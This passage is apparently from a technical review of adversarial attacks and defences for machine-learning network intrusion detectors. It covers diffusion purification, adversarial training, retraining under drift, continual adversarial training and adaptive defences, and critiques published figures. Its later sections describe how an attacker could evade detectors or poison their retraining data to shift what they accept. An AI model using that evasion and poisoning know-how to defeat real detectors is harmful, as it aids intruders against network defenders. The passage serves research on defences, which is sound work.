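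*Keep It Real* (2025) describes a full-gradient attack on a weaker purifier with only nine steps. The system withstood the attack on nine of 64 images that it had classified correctly (14.1%). The attack took two days on two high-end graphics cards. *FlowPure* (2025) tests a purifier based on normalizing flows, a kind of generative model unrelated to network flows. Against an attacker with full access, robust accuracy was at most 43% on CIFAR-10 and below 17% on CIFAR-100, and the paper calls none of the purifiers it tested practical in that setting.

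Weaker attackers do much worse: DiffPure's accuracy was about 83% under two black-box attacks that Kang and colleagues ran. Purification might therefore help against an outsider who can only send traffic and observe the result. But the outsider could train a substitute purifier and classifier and transfer attacks from those.

### What the intrusion-detection studies attacked

Merzouk and colleagues computed all five attacks on the classifier alone and mention DiffAttack only as future work. The 78% is therefore accuracy against an attacker who doesn't know about the purifier. Merzouk's thesis describes the tests as a worst case because the attacks could change every feature, and suggests that further limits on the attacker could only improve the results. That is true only of limits on what the attacker can change, because an attacker who knows about the purifier could do far more damage.

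Such a test would be easy to run. The purifier is tiny compared with those for images, and its intermediate values for one flow would take up about 2 megabytes. An attack with 100 PGD steps, each averaged over 20 random runs, would need about 2.3 trillion multiplications, which would take three to four seconds per flow at the speed estimated for RePO+.

Testing with BPDA alone would not be enough. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that BPDA works well when a purifier, such as image compression, barely changes its input. Diffusion purifiers change even clean inputs considerably, so treating them as if they returned the input unchanged gives misleading gradients.

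Hashemi and Keller attacked the complete detector. Their attacker has a copy of it with all its parameters. For each malicious packet, the attacker tries changing the delay, splitting the packet or inserting a fake one until the detector's score falls below the threshold. An attacker could make these changes to real traffic. Average detection by the packet version of the detector fell by only 2.4 points, compared with 26.7 for Kitsune.

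This is much better evidence than an attack on the classifier alone, but it still has gaps. The attacker stops once a packet passes the local copy, which uses one random set of masks, but the deployed detector draws different masks and may still raise an alarm. A more careful attacker would test each change with many sets of masks and keep only those that usually pass, which is the idea behind EOT. The search also considered one packet at a time and covered only the first 25,000 packets of each attack. The 62.1% is best read as an upper limit.

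### Faster purifiers

Merzouk and colleagues made purification faster by dividing the noise into 100 steps instead of 1,000. Purifying UNSW-NB15 flows then took 19 passes instead of 46, and accuracy under FGSM stayed at 78%. By the same calculation as before, 19 passes require about 120 times as much computation as the classifier. On NSL-KDD, accuracy was 77.9% with 11 passes, compared with 78.4% with 54 passes.

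Image purifiers can use even fewer steps. *ADBM* (2024) compares two ways of removing the noise. With the standard random method, cutting the number of steps from 100 to 1 lowered clean accuracy from 90.5% to 17.6%. With DDIM, which adds no fresh noise while removing the old, the same cut lowered clean accuracy only from 93.5% to 91.8%, and robust accuracy stayed at about 41%. If this worked for flows, purification would take about 6 times as many multiplications as the classifier, instead of 280 times as many.

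Purifiers with fewer steps are also easier to attack properly. *NADD* (2026) limits its purifier to 38 steps on CIFAR-10, few enough to compute full gradients when testing it. *TARO* (2026) reports that one-step denoising and a version of DiffPure both fell to 0.0% under DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth changes across an image instead of changing pixels separately. TARO's own purifier kept 90.1%, but DiffPure also looked strong until other researchers attacked it. Smooth changes to an image have no obvious equivalent in a list of flow features, so these figures are weak evidence of how a one-step purifier would perform on traffic.

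Research on traffic has moved more slowly. *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a survey, still describes purification as "a potential direction" for intrusion detection. Diffusion models for tabular data have been used in this field for other purposes, such as synthesising attacks on 5G networks in *Diff-DDoS* (2026). A natural next experiment would be to run a one-step purifier on flows, attack it with full gradients and report detection by attack type at a fixed false-alarm rate.

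## How well the defences cope with new attacks and changing traffic

Researchers usually test a defence against the attack, perturbation budget and kind of traffic they designed it for, but all of these can change once the detector is in use. The detector may face an attack method missing from its training data, a larger or different kind of perturbation, or real altered traffic instead of edited feature values. It also faces traffic drift, the change over time in what ordinary and malicious traffic look like. Adversarial training has been studied most on these points, and its protection often does not extend far beyond the examples in its training data.

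| Defence | New attack methods and larger perturbations | Real altered traffic | What to retrain after drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Uneven protection; the new attack has to go into the training data | Works if edited examples resemble real ones | The detector, on new adversarial examples |
| Defensive distillation | Fails against attacks that avoid its vanishing gradients | Little evidence | Both networks, one after the other |
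| Knowledge distillation | Depends on the attack in the student's training | Little evidence | The teacher, then every student |
| Purification | Needs no examples of the attack, but the best amount of noise depends on the budget | Little evidence | The purifier and usually the classifier |
| Reconstruction error | Needs no examples of the attack | Lost little detection to altered packets in one test | The autoencoder and the alarm threshold |

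### Why robustness to one change need not cover another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that robustness to one kind of change can rule out robustness to another. They used the classification problem from Tsipras and co-authors on which the earlier example, with one reliable feature and 100 weak ones, was based. In the version here, the reliable feature is always +1 or −1, and the attacker can now change it too. One attacker can change every feature by up to 0.6. Another can change the features by a total of 2, and can put all of that change into one feature. The table gives the detection rates of two simple detectors.

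| Detector | Unaltered attacks | Small changes to every feature | One large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% | 99.7% |
| Reliable feature alone | 95% | 95% | 0% |

A detector that relies on one reliable feature withstands many small changes to the weak features, but one large change to the reliable feature defeats it. The opposite is true of a detector that relies on the weak features. In the setting that Tramèr and Boneh studied, no classifier does better than guessing on average across the two attacks. A flow whose reliable feature looks malicious and whose weak features look benign could be an attack after many small changes or a benign flow after one large change, and a classifier has to give both the same label.

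The result is less severe for intrusion detection, because attackers alter only malicious flows. A detector could raise an alarm if either the reliable feature or the weak average looks malicious. It would catch at least 95% of attacks that use either kind of change alone, but it would also wrongly flag about 5% of benign flows. An attacker could still evade it about half the time by combining half of each change, which makes the reliable feature negative and moves the weak average to zero.

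Tramèr and Boneh found similar conflicts in image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against small changes to every pixel had 71.0% accuracy under that attack. When the attacker could choose between those changes and rotating or shifting the image, accuracy fell to 8.7%. Training on the more harmful of the two attacks for each image raised it to 65.7%, but an attacker who mixed the two lowered it to 56.0%.

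The computation needed for adversarial training against several perturbation types grows in proportion to the number of types. With ten-step attacks, an update takes about 31 units of computation for three types, compared with 11 for one. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020), which describes ordinary adversarial training as overfitting to one perturbation type, proposes a method that needs less computation and does not use all the types at once. If each batch used only one type, an update would again take about 11 units.

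Training on several attacks can also make a network seem more robust than it is. On MNIST, a network trained on three types of perturbation partly learned to mask its gradients. Tramèr and Boneh then ran attacks that need no gradients, and one of them, Pointwise, lowered the network's accuracy to about 50%.

### Eight attacks on flow detectors

In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) compared eight attacks on 15 detectors, using 6.3 million flows from NF-UQ-NIDS, which combines several datasets in a common format. Alatawi computed the adversarial flows on one small neural network and transferred them to the other detectors. An attack succeeded if the detector labelled an altered malicious flow as normal.

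Adversarial training lowered the average attack success rate from 0.56 to 0.25. Alatawi calls this a reduction of 44.46%, but it is a reduction of about 55%. The published figure is close to the share that remained (0.25 divided by 0.56), which was probably reported as the reduction by mistake. The abstract gives a starting rate of 0.41, which doesn't fit the paper's detection rates. Before this training, the detectors caught an average of 87% of unaltered attacks, but 67% when the test set also included altered ones. If that set contained all the altered and unaltered test attacks, the detectors must have missed about 55% of the altered ones, which agrees with 0.56.

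The improvement varied greatly between attacks. The table gives success rates for four of them. ZOO estimates gradients from queries, and CW∞ is a version of the Carlini and Wagner attack that limits how much any one feature can change.

| Attack | Ordinary ensembles | Adversarially trained models | Adversarially trained ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0 |
| PGD | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0 |
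| CW∞ | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0 |
| ZOO | – | 0.44 | 0.27 |

Adversarial training was almost fully effective against FGSM and PGD, but ordinary ensembles did much better than the adversarially trained models against CW∞. An operator who tested only FGSM and PGD would therefore overestimate how well adversarial training protects a detector.

The retrained detectors' training data included about 820,000 examples from all eight attacks, so none of these attacks was new to them. ZOO still succeeded 44% of the time. To test the detectors against an unseen attack, Alatawi could have trained them on seven attacks and tested them on the eighth, then repeated this for each attack.

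The retrained detectors also chose between three labels, "normal", "attack" and "adversarial", while the originals had only the first two. A detector with the third label can do well by recognising traces left by the attack software. Those traces seem to be strong, because a separate classifier identified with 97% accuracy which of the eight attacks had produced a flow, and was almost perfect for FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and ZOO. A new attack, or an old one with different settings, might not leave the same traces. Alatawi also did not recompute the attacks on the retrained detectors, so even the average attack success rate of 0.03 against the ensemble applies only to an attacker who does not adapt.

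### Larger perturbations

Even a proof of robustness covers only perturbations within a set budget. Training with a larger budget may help, but it can also cause more false alarms if the altered attacks start to look like benign traffic.

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, tested a PGD-trained ensemble of six models (ε = 0.02 on standardised features) on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 against two perturbations that need no gradients. "Morphing" adds 0.05 standard deviations to every feature, and "injection" adds random noise with a standard deviation of the same size. The trained ensemble's accuracy was 48.9% under morphing and 53.4% under injection, slightly worse than an ordinary ensemble's 49.1% and 54.5%.

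They conclude that adversarial training may be insufficient against this different kind of attack. But morphing also moves each feature 2.5 times as far as the attack used in training was allowed to, which could explain part of the failure. A fairer test would have included morphing at 0.02 and PGD at 0.05. The ensemble also had little to learn from the training attack, since PGD at ε = 0.02 lowered the ordinary ensemble's accuracy only from 98.3% to 95.9%.

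### From edited features to real attacks

A defender can generate feature-space examples quickly, but they may not resemble anything an attacker can produce. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on such unrealistic examples still protects against realistic attacks. They compared it with training on realistic examples for text, botnet and malware classifiers.

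For text, the unrealistic examples contained substituted characters, such as "pKorly" for "poorly", while the realistic attack, TextFooler, replaced words with synonyms. For botnet traffic, the unrealistic examples came from PGD, and the realistic attack, FENCE, keeps related features consistent. For Windows malware, the realistic attack, AIMED, alters the program file and runs it in an isolated environment to check that it still works. The table gives robust accuracy against the realistic attack.

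| Classifier | No defence | Unrealistic training examples | Realistic training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Neris botnet | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on unrealistic adversarial examples gave partial protection for text, apparently full protection for botnets and almost none for malware. Generating four times as many examples did not help with text or malware. The paper's discussion gives 99.7% for botnet traffic instead of 100%, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.

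Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the results by comparing the directions in which the attacks moved each sample, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. PGD and FENCE had an average similarity of 0.88 to 0.97 and mainly changed the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. For malware, PGD and AIMED had a similarity of only 0.39, and AIMED's changes were far larger. Direction cannot fully explain the results, because the two text attacks had similarities of about 0.9. The character swaps produced examples in a smaller region than the synonyms did, so they did not cover some of the classifier's weaknesses.

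Realistic adversarial examples take longer to generate than unrealistic ones, and the difference depends on the kind of data. For botnet traffic, FENCE took 0.95 seconds per example, about eight times as long as PGD's 0.12 seconds. For malware, AIMED took 45.3 seconds per example and PGD took 0.002, so the experiment's 1,500 examples would take almost 19 hours with AIMED and 3 seconds with PGD. An operator could make a small batch of realistic examples, check whether PGD examples move samples in similar directions, and generate a full realistic set only if they do not.

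The botnet result is encouraging for intrusion detection, but it is weaker than the 100% figure makes it look. FENCE edits features under constraints rather than sending packets. Dyrmishi and colleagues also give no false-alarm rates, and a detector that flags most traffic can easily catch every altered attack. Before any defence, the area under the ROC curve was only 0.80 for the Virut detector and 0.64 for a third botnet, Rbot, so these detectors separated botnet from ordinary traffic poorly. Realistic training lowered the Virut detector's area to 0.72, while PGD training left it at 0.79.

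Hashemi and Keller came closer to real traffic by delaying, splitting and inserting packets in their attack on RePO+. A direct test of adversarial training would compare a detector trained on edited features with one trained on features extracted from working, altered traffic. Both would be tested on new altered traffic sent through a network, at the same false-alarm rate.

### How drift affects each defence

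Traffic changes even when nobody is trying to evade the detector, because organisations install new applications, staff change how they work, and attackers adopt new tools. When Zaro split the data by time instead of at random, the CNN's detection rate fell more on adversarial examples than on unaltered traffic, which suggests that robustness could fade faster than ordinary detection. But near-copies of flows in the random split explain part of the drop, and five days of laboratory traffic cannot show how quickly either declines over months.

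New attacks and changing traffic cause different problems for different defences. An adversarially trained detector still withstands modified versions of the attacks it was trained on, but those may no longer be the attacks that matter. In distillation, an outdated teacher model passes its errors on to its students, so the operator has to update the teacher before retraining them.

Purification could hide new attacks for the same reason it can erase rare ones. The diffusion model's training data contains no examples of a new attack, so the purifier is even less likely to preserve it. Retraining only the classifier would not solve this, because the purifier could remove the evidence before the flow reaches the classifier.

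An anomaly detector may flag new but harmless traffic. If a new application produces 1% of the flows on a network with 10 million flows a day, and its autoencoder reconstructs them badly, the detector could raise 100,000 more false alarms a day until the operator retrains it.

### How often to retrain

The best interval between updates depends on how quickly detection declines and how much each update costs. Suppose that every day without an update adds v missed attacks to the daily total, that each missed attack costs m and that an update costs C. If the operator retrains every T days, the average daily cost is

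C/T + v·m·T/2.

The first term is the cost of retraining and the second is the cost of letting the detector become outdated. The total is lowest when

T = √(2C / (v·m)).

With invented figures of C = $5,000, v = 1 and m = $100, the best interval between updates is 10 days and the average cost is $1,000 a day. If a defence makes each update four times as expensive, the best interval becomes 20 days, and the daily retraining cost and the daily losses from outdated detection both double. A defence that looks affordable for one training run can therefore leave a detector less accurate on current traffic, because the operator updates it less often.

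Collecting and labelling traffic may account for most of the cost of updating a small flow detector, so even an 11-fold increase in computing might raise that cost very little. For malware detectors that need working samples, generating those samples could account for much of the cost of an update.

### Continual adversarial training

elShehaby, Kotha and Matrawy (2024), in *Introducing Adaptive Continuous Adversarial Training (ACAT) to Enhance ML Robustness*, proposed retraining a detector repeatedly on adversarial examples collected while it is in use. A separate network looks for altered inputs by examining the detector's internal features. The system stores the inputs it finds and adds them to the next training session. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* cites a 2025 version for network intrusion detectors, but the 2024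 experiment used a spam filter.

The filter classified 98.1% of unaltered test emails correctly. Before retraining, its accuracy was 69.7% on a test set that included emails altered with TextFooler. The researchers then compared two ways of updating it over three sessions.

Fine-tuning simply continues training on the new examples, which can make a network lose what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered for the earlier data:

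loss = L(new data) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i before the session, Fᵢ estimates how important that weight was, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

| | Test set with altered emails | Original training emails |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 69.7% | 99.55% |
| Fine-tuning, three sessions | 96.4% | As low as 97.81% |
| EWC, three sessions | 88.0% | About 99.6% |

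EWC avoided forgetting but gained much less robustness than fine-tuning. elShehaby and colleagues call the difference between the methods insignificant because their confidence intervals mostly overlap, but the published averages and standard deviations give 95% intervals that do not overlap after the third session: about 94.8% to 97.9% for fine-tuning and 86.5% to 89.5% for EWC. Fine-tuning also raised the error rate on the original emails from 0.45% to as much as 2.19%. The researchers measured forgetting only on training emails, so it is unknown how retraining affects the error rate on new, unaltered emails.

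The method also classified emails faster, taking 12.58 seconds for 10,000 emails, compared with 41.69 seconds for a system that checked every email for alterations first. It is faster because it runs that check later, separately from processing incoming mail. The check still requires computing, and altered emails can get through until the next training session.

### Learning from traffic that an attacker controls

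Retraining needs correct labels, and detecting that an input was altered does not show whether it is malicious. In the spam experiment, the dataset supplied the labels. On a computer network, an operator might assume that every altered flow is malicious, but those labels would be unreliable if the neural network that detects alterations made many mistakes.

The adversarial-example detector in the spam experiment found all the altered emails in its test set but also flagged 7% of the normal ones. At the same rates, on a network with 10 million flows a day, 80 of them evasive, it would send about 700,000 ordinary flows to the next training session along with the 80 evasive ones. Labelling them all as malicious would teach the intrusion detector to raise false alarms on ordinary traffic. A person would have to check the labels, or the system would need a far lower false-positive rate.

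An attacker could cause such mistakes deliberately by poisoning the training data, which elShehaby and colleagues did not test. Harmless flows that look altered could enter the training data with the wrong label and increase false alarms until staff stop trusting the detector. Malicious flows that pass as normal could teach the detector to accept similar attacks.

The danger depends on the attacker's share of the training data, and balancing the classes can greatly increase that share. In the spam experiment, the researchers repeated examples from the smaller class until spam and legitimate emails were about equally common. On the example network, 80 flows are only 0.0008% of a day's traffic, but if balancing repeats them until they make up half of the training set, an attacker who sent all 80 controls half of it.

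An attacker can gradually change what an anomaly detector accepts if the detector is updated on accepted traffic. Suppose a detector uses one feature, treats the average of the traffic it accepted last week as normal and accepts anything within 2 units of that average. Honest traffic averages 0, and an attacker supplies a share s of the accepted traffic, always at the upper limit. After many updates, the average settles at 2s/(1 − s). An attacker who supplies 5% of the accepted traffic raises the upper limit from 2.0 to only about 2.1, while one who supplies half raises it to 4.0. A small share may have a larger effect on an autoencoder, because the autoencoder can learn to reconstruct a rare pattern without changing how it reconstructs other traffic.

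Operators can reduce the risk by limiting how many training flows come from any one source, checking each update on a fixed set of trusted traffic and keeping the previous version of the detector. These precautions add work to each update. The trusted set also becomes outdated, so someone has to add newly verified traffic to it.

### Defences that adjust during detection

Some recent systems adapt to each flow without retraining. Olukola and Rahimi's system combines six classifiers and calculates a suspicion score from three signals: the uncertainty of the combined prediction, the disagreement between the classifiers, and the flow's distance from typical benign traffic. If the distance is large, the system treats the flow as an attack such as morphing or injection. Otherwise it treats the flow as a gradient attack. It then weights the three signals to suit that group of attacks and gives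 more votes to the classifiers that did best against it.

Each classifier's vote is weighted by the cube of its accuracy, so a classifier with 90% accuracy against a group of attacks gets almost six times as much weight as one with 50%. The system learns these weights from six known attacks before deployment, so it chooses between prepared responses and does not learn from new traffic.

Across seven attacks on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the system averaged 84.8% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for the adversarially trained ensemble. Almost all of the gain came from injection, where the system's accuracy was 83.8% and the other ensemble's was 53.4%. Injection was among the attacks used to set the system's weights, while the other ensemble had trained only on PGD. On average, the system did slightly worse than the other ensemble against gradient attacks. On UNSW-NB15, it did no better than an ordinary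 ensemble (52.7% accuracy compared with 52.9%).

Accuracy on unaltered traffic was 96.3%, compared with 98.3% for the ordinary ensemble, so the error rate more than doubled. The full system took 0.16 milliseconds per flow. Skipping some calculations for clear cases raised this to 0.20 milliseconds, because deciding which flows could skip them took longer than the calculations themselves. The threshold for calling a flow adversarial allowed 10% false positives. If the operator treated these warnings as alarms, a network with 10 million flows a day could have up to a million false alarms daily.

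Olukola and Rahimi tested attacks designed with knowledge of the system, but these attacks were weak. The stronger one left the defended system with 94.4% accuracy and the undefended ensemble with 95.8%. Plain FGSM had lowered the undefended ensemble's accuracy slightly further, to 95.1%. Neither adaptive attack reduced the suspicion score, although both were designed partly to do so. The test is therefore weak evidence that the defence can withstand adaptive attacks.

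*Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) describes a defence meant to mislead attackers while they are still studying a detector. The system monitors signals such as response time and processor use for sudden changes that might indicate probing. It then adds random noise to traffic features before classification, with more noise for features that have moved further from their usual values. For example, a packet size of 600 bytes might become 603. An attacker who alters traffic and watches the response should then get less reliable information about the detector's decision boundary.

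They tested this on a random forest with three attacks, and accuracy rose in all of them. But detection fell each time.

| Attack | Accuracy, before / after | Attacks detected, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Silent probing | 85.2% / 89.1% | 18% / 3% |
| Transferred examples | 25.5% / 61.5% | 95% / 42% |
| Search along the decision boundary | 17.0% / 90.0% | 10% / 1% |

Accuracy after silent probing was 89.06%, which is also the share of benign flows in the test data. A detector that never raised an alarm would have scored the same. Accuracy rose because false alarms fell from about 6% to 0.4% of benign flows, even though the detector missed nearly all the attacks. An operator could have got a similar effect by raising the alarm threshold.

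Other figures in the paper also need caution. The text gives 89.1% accuracy for transferred examples, while the table of results gives 61.5%. For the boundary test, which used only 100 flows, the paper reports 90% accuracy and a 1% detection rate. That combination is impossible. An accuracy of 90% means ten errors, so if nearly all attacks were missed, at most ten flows were malicious, and detecting even one of them would give a rate of at least 10%. The paper also reports 99.25% accuracy when the system adds noise only after detecting a change, but only 100 of the 1.3 million flows in that test were altered, too few to affect the overall accuracy, which was the same without the defence.

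The defence added at most 5.95% to the running time. Ennaji and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the noise. Such an attacker could send the same kind of flow many times and average the responses, or probe slowly enough to avoid the sudden changes that trigger the defence.
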